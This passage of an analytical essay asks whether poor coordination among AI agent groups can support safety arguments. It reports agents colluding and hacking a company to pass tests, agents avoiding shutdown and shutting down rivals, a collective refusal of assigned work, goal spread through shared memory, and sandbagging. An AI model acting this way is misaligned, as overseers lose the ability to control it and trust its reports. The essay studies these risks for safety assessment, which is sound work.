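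The path is also less likely because it has so many stages. If each of the five stages had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five would be about 17%. This illustrative figure could be too low if success at one stage made the next easier, for example by weakening monitoring. It could also be too high, since the company and governments would have time to react between stages. A forecast about the first stage is weak evidence of how likely the last one is.

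### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Cotra's path would be more likely if groups of agents tended to develop larger goals than their members started with. Anderson argues that they will, through three processes he calls formation, drift and selection. He credits the core of the argument to a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk that swarms of agents could lead indirectly to a takeover.

Formation is the tendency of agents with ambitious goals to get stuck and look for help because they need more computing power, skill and permissions than they have.

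Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals, and 9 of those 10 get stuck, along with 10% of the other 990. About 108 agents are then looking for help, and 8% of them are ambitious. If better models reduce the rate at which ordinary agents get stuck to 1%, only about 19 agents are looking for help, and nearly half of them are ambitious. This is why Anderson expects the effect to strengthen as models improve.

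But in both cases, 9 ambitious agents are looking for help. The process makes the groups that form more ambitious on average without making ambitious groups more common. Ambitious groups would become more common only if more agents acquired ambitious goals or if agents with such goals got better at recruiting others.

The July incident fits only part of this account. The agents did look for one another after getting stuck, but most were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their only goal was to pass. A developer can therefore cause a large group to form around a minor goal by giving many agents a task they can't do.

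If agents in a group sometimes acquire new goals as they drift, Anderson expects the more ambitious goals to spread further, because agents that hold them want more influence over others. Alex Mallen made a similar argument before the July incident in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. Mallen calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because an agent with such a goal gains a helper each time another agent adopts it. An agent that only wants to finish its own task has less to gain from changing other agents' goals.

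Mallen describes several ways a goal could spread. An agent might leave traces of it in shared code or on the internet, where other copies would read them and continue the behaviour, even if nobody intended this. An agent with a hidden deployment could also alter other copies' instructions or memory files, or tamper with the servers that run the model. In a milder example, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" for a time on the social network X. Mallen thinks this trait spread through what the model read online.

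Agents with narrow goals might also develop broader ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that agents that mainly want to score well could adopt more ambitious aims while carrying out difficult projects, and that these aims might then spread to other copies through shared text or memory.

The July group didn't drift in that way. Its methods became much more ambitious, going from guessing at answers to breaking into a company, but its aim was still to pass the test. However, a few days may be too short for drift to appear. Anderson says it is still unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones after accounting for how hard agents try to spread them.

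When an operator disrupts groups of agents, selection favors the most persistent ones, and Anderson expects the survivors to be more covert and more ambitious too. Mallen suggests this is because an agent with a long-term goal can wait for a better opportunity, while one that cares only about its current task can't, so it may take risks that get it caught.

Anderson notes, as evidence for selection, that agents set up their message board again after OpenAI cleared it. This is fairly weak evidence, because the testing restarted with new agents and clearing the board didn't filter out the less persistent ones. The new agents did much the same thing because they had similar training and met similar obstacles.

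Training could produce a slower kind of selection. Developers will almost certainly train future models on accounts of the incident, and at least some OpenAI models were in contact with the group during training. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect. But if such incidents keep happening, each generation of models might learn from the last that forming a group is what agents do.

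Ambitious AI agents could be dangerous even if they had no realistic way of achieving their goals. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could give models a tendency to seek power regardless of whether it is useful. Taylor therefore finds it too reassuring to assume, as many accounts of AI takeover do, that an AI would act only if it had a plausible chance of success. Models are already very good at tasks with clear tests of success, such as hacking, and much worse at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. They could therefore carry out dangerous steps in a plan that was bound to fail.

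The attack on Hugging Face combined skilled steps with a poor plan, although the agents were seeking test results rather than power. If Taylor is right, an attempt to seize power could fail because it needs every part to work, but still do serious damage through the parts that need only one success. He expects this danger to arrive before agents can make well-judged takeover attempts.

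## Whether a coordination limit can be relied on as a safeguard

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the model couldn't do the harm even if it tried, which safety researchers call an inability argument. Other safety arguments claim that the model wouldn't try or that people would stop it. An inability argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals, which are hard to find out. As long as a model can't break into a bank's computers, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try.

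Poor coordination could support such an argument about groups of agents. A developer or regulator could rely on it only if four things were true:

- The harm requires many agents to work together.
- Nobody can organize the agents, whether a person, a program or one of the agents themselves.
- Groups fail at this kind of work even when their members are trying to succeed and have good tools.
- The failure also holds for the models that people will be running while the assessment is in force.

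The July incident makes the condition about organizers hard to meet, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face found organizers among themselves.

Repeated failure also does not prove that a group is unable to coordinate. If a group fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A group with a 3% success rate has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To be confident that the chance of any success in 50 attempts is below 5%, a developer would need about 2,900 failures in a row. If the runs all fail for the same reason, because they use copies of one model in one setting, they provide little evidence about other settings.

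### How developers use inability arguments

Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot risk report that its model lacked the abilities to carry out complex sabotage reliably. A similar argument is central to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the models the company had on 15 July. The report first claims that these models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for checking on them.

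Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment in its models and takes this as evidence that there is none, since the models probably couldn't have hidden it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many other claims in its assessment would fail if this one did. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would always notice a problem. Its models had hacked real websites during tests, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

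Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

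So both the developer and its outside reviewers base their conclusions on the inability of models in general, not on a finding that groups of agents coordinate badly. No heading in the August report's section on misalignment mentions coordination or collusion. Two earlier Anthropic documents, the *Risk Report* (2026) for February and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, each had a section titled "Limited opportunity for collusion". That title suggests a different argument, based on lack of opportunity rather than inability. Agents may get an opportunity to collude as soon as somebody connects them.

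Anthropic's August report considers eight routes to catastrophe, two of which involve a model helping a later one, either by leaving a backdoor in code or by tampering with training data. This is coordination of a sort, but it doesn't require many agents to act at once.

The report also contains two cases of agents affecting one another, described in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). In the first, Anthropic accidentally put several Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems in an environment where they shared files, tools and a usage allowance. The agents shut down rivals and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. In the second, agents with a shared notebook were looking for training data that could make a model misaligned without human reviewers noticing. One agent wrote in the notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety checks.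 The others then refused to continue as well, so the agents reached a common position against their instructions without anyone asking them to. Anthropic called this concerning, even though many people would approve of the refusal, because the same pattern on a larger scale could cause more serious problems.

In judging the severity of its models' break-ins, Anthropic pointed out that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. That is a fair reason to consider these incidents less serious than the one at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the agents were unable to coordinate. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with others.

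### Failing for the wrong reason

A group of AI agents can fail a test because its members aren't motivated to cooperate. OpenAI's o3 could play the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues devised, but it often withheld what it knew. Someone who saw only its low score might have concluded that it couldn't do the task. A malicious user could fix this with better instructions, and training could fix it for every copy of the model at once.

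Poor tools can also make agents seem worse at coordinating than they are. If Anthropic had given up after its agents' first failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, before the agents moved to a better platform, the failures would have looked like good evidence that dozens of agents can't manage a long proof.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A group would normally need some coordination to do this, because one member that tried hard could reveal what the group can do. But copies of one model might manage it without exchanging messages if each recognized the test and responded the same way. An argument from poor coordination therefore needs separate evidence that the models aren't hiding what they can do, which is also the subject of Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities.

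Inability arguments can still be useful. If testers give a group good tools, clear instructions and a strong incentive, and it still fails, inability becomes the most likely explanation. But most published experiments on groups were designed to measure how agents behave in one fixed arrangement, not to find the arrangement in which they do best.

### From one model to the next

Even a sound result applies only to the model tested. Anthropic says one limitation of the August report is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Coordination has already changed this way on one test, the hidden-profile puzzle, where Mythos 5 did far better than any other model.

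General measures of ability may not give much warning of such a jump. Zvi compares two results for Model 2, the most capable model covered by the August report, which Anthropic uses only internally. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a combined index of capabilities, which he equates to about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

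Testers are also running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Anthropic admitted that, for Model 2, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before release, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models, but nobody has a comparable trend for coordination.

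More access to a developer's data doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold, they will find it even harder to agree on whether an undefined coordination limit still holds.

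This limit can also be expected to weaken as developers train agents to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such training would replace elaborate prompts, and OpenAI has since confirmed that it trains its leading models to delegate work to subagents. Anderson considers the August report's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but expects many of its arguments to fail as capabilities increase, especially with more training of this kind. He also thinks Anthropic underestimates the risk that a great many agents go wrong at once.

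Reid and colleagues warn more generally that some methods of overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not last. Poor coordination is one such property. A regulator that accepted it as a safeguard would need to set an expiry date for that acceptance, or a rule that it lapses whenever the developer releases a new model or changes how it trains agents to work together.

### Few tests of groups

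A regulator would currently have little evidence for judging whether a coordination limit is a reliable safeguard. With each major model, developers usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anderson found only two sources of multi-agent tests in these documents, the system card for Claude Opus 5 and *Vending-Bench Arena*.

He describes the tests in the Opus 5 card as basic evaluations of multi-agent capability. Such tests measure what agents can achieve together when asked, which is the right kind of evidence for an inability argument. But a basic test can't establish the limits of what a group could do with more members, more time or better tools.

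*Vending-Bench Arena* measures how well an agent makes money when it competes with other agents running their own simulated businesses. It gives agents opportunities to lie, form cartels or threaten their rivals, so it is more useful for testing whether they tend to do these things than how well they can coordinate. A high score is little evidence of teamwork, since an agent can get one by beating the others, and a low score isn't evidence of poor coordination, because the agents have no common project. The test can show that agents collude, but not that they are unable to run a large joint operation.

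Nearly all other safety tests examine one agent at a time. Anderson accepts that such a test might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour in a single agent as in a group, but it can't show how a larger group would develop or what the group could do. No test of a single agent would have shown that hundreds of agents would create mailboxes, vetoes and signed messages within a week.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar problem for loss-of-control risk as a whole. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and it is hard to set a confident limit on it even a few months ahead. Cotra worries that plans for outside auditors to verify companies' safety claims are premature given the state of the science, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could check. A regulator could hold a developer to the claim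 "our agents coordinate badly" only if it were made in that form, with a stated task, group size and success rate.

### What a temporary limit is worth

Defenders of the argument can accept all this and still value a temporary limit. If groups of agents can't yet carry out the largest projects, developers have some time to learn how groups behave while the groups' failures are still survivable. Developers can also influence how long the limit lasts, because agents improve at teamwork partly through the training developers choose to give them. A company could hold back its most ambitious team training until it had tests for the results. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to work on safety, so companies may be willing to do this. But a company that waited would risk losing customers to one that didn't.

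Assessing a limit takes up some of this time. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after the date the August report covers. With the same delay, a limit that lasted six months would be more than half over before anyone outside the company had checked it.

A better defence is that large joint projects need a lot of communication, which leaves evidence. In the shared notebook case, a person noticed after three days that work was slow, investigated, and found the note that had started the refusal. Investigators could also reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face from what the agents had written. This advantage is greatest for harms that need many parts to fit together, such as a seizure of power, which are also the harms for which a coordination limit matters most. It is small for price-matching and other behaviour that needs no messages.

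Such evidence would remain useful even if the coordination limit disappeared, because agents that coordinated well would still have to exchange information. But it supports a different safety argument, that people would notice the agents and stop them, which depends on somebody looking in time. In both cases, people understood what the agents had been doing only afterward.

### A more informative test

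A good test would vary the conditions to find those in which a group does best, and show whether the group can do more than its members could separately. Kim and colleagues equalized the budgets but tested only small teams, while Anthropic's search for security flaws used a large group but didn't equalize the budgets. No published experiment appears to combine large groups, equal budgets and systematic changes to the conditions.

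Suppose that testers give 64 agents a million tokens each. They should compare this group with a single agent that has 64 million tokens, to see whether using a group helps at all. They should also compare it with 64 agents that have a million tokens each but no contact, which would separate the benefit of communicating from the benefit of making many attempts. All the agents should run on the same model. The testers could then vary four things:

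| What to vary | Possible settings | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 4, 16, 64 or 256 agents | Whether coordination breaks down as groups grow |
| Channel | A few short messages; a forum; a forum and access to each other's files | Whether poor tools cause the failures |
| Incentive | An instruction to cooperate; a reward for one's own part; a reward for the group's result | Whether weak motivation causes them |
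| Task structure | A search where one success is enough; a project where every part must work | Which kinds of harm the limit applies to |

These settings give 72 combinations, so 30 runs of each would take 2,160 runs per model, plus the comparisons. The total budget is the same for every group size, so each member of a larger group has less to work with. The testers would have to repeat part of the experiment with a bigger budget to check that large groups weren't failing for that reason. Some runs should also last for days, since the July agents took that long to develop their organization.

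Thirty failures in one combination would still be consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%. The testers would therefore use the first round to find the most successful arrangement, and could use most of their remaining runs to test it further. They could also train a copy of the model for teamwork on harmless tasks. If groups of that copy still failed, motivation would be an unlikely explanation, and the result would also be some evidence about the next generation of models.

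The coordination-limit argument would have real support if large groups with good tools and shared rewards did no better than a single agent on projects where every part must work. But poor coordination could not be relied on as a safeguard for that kind of task if the groups clearly did better in even one arrangement, however badly they did in the other 71.
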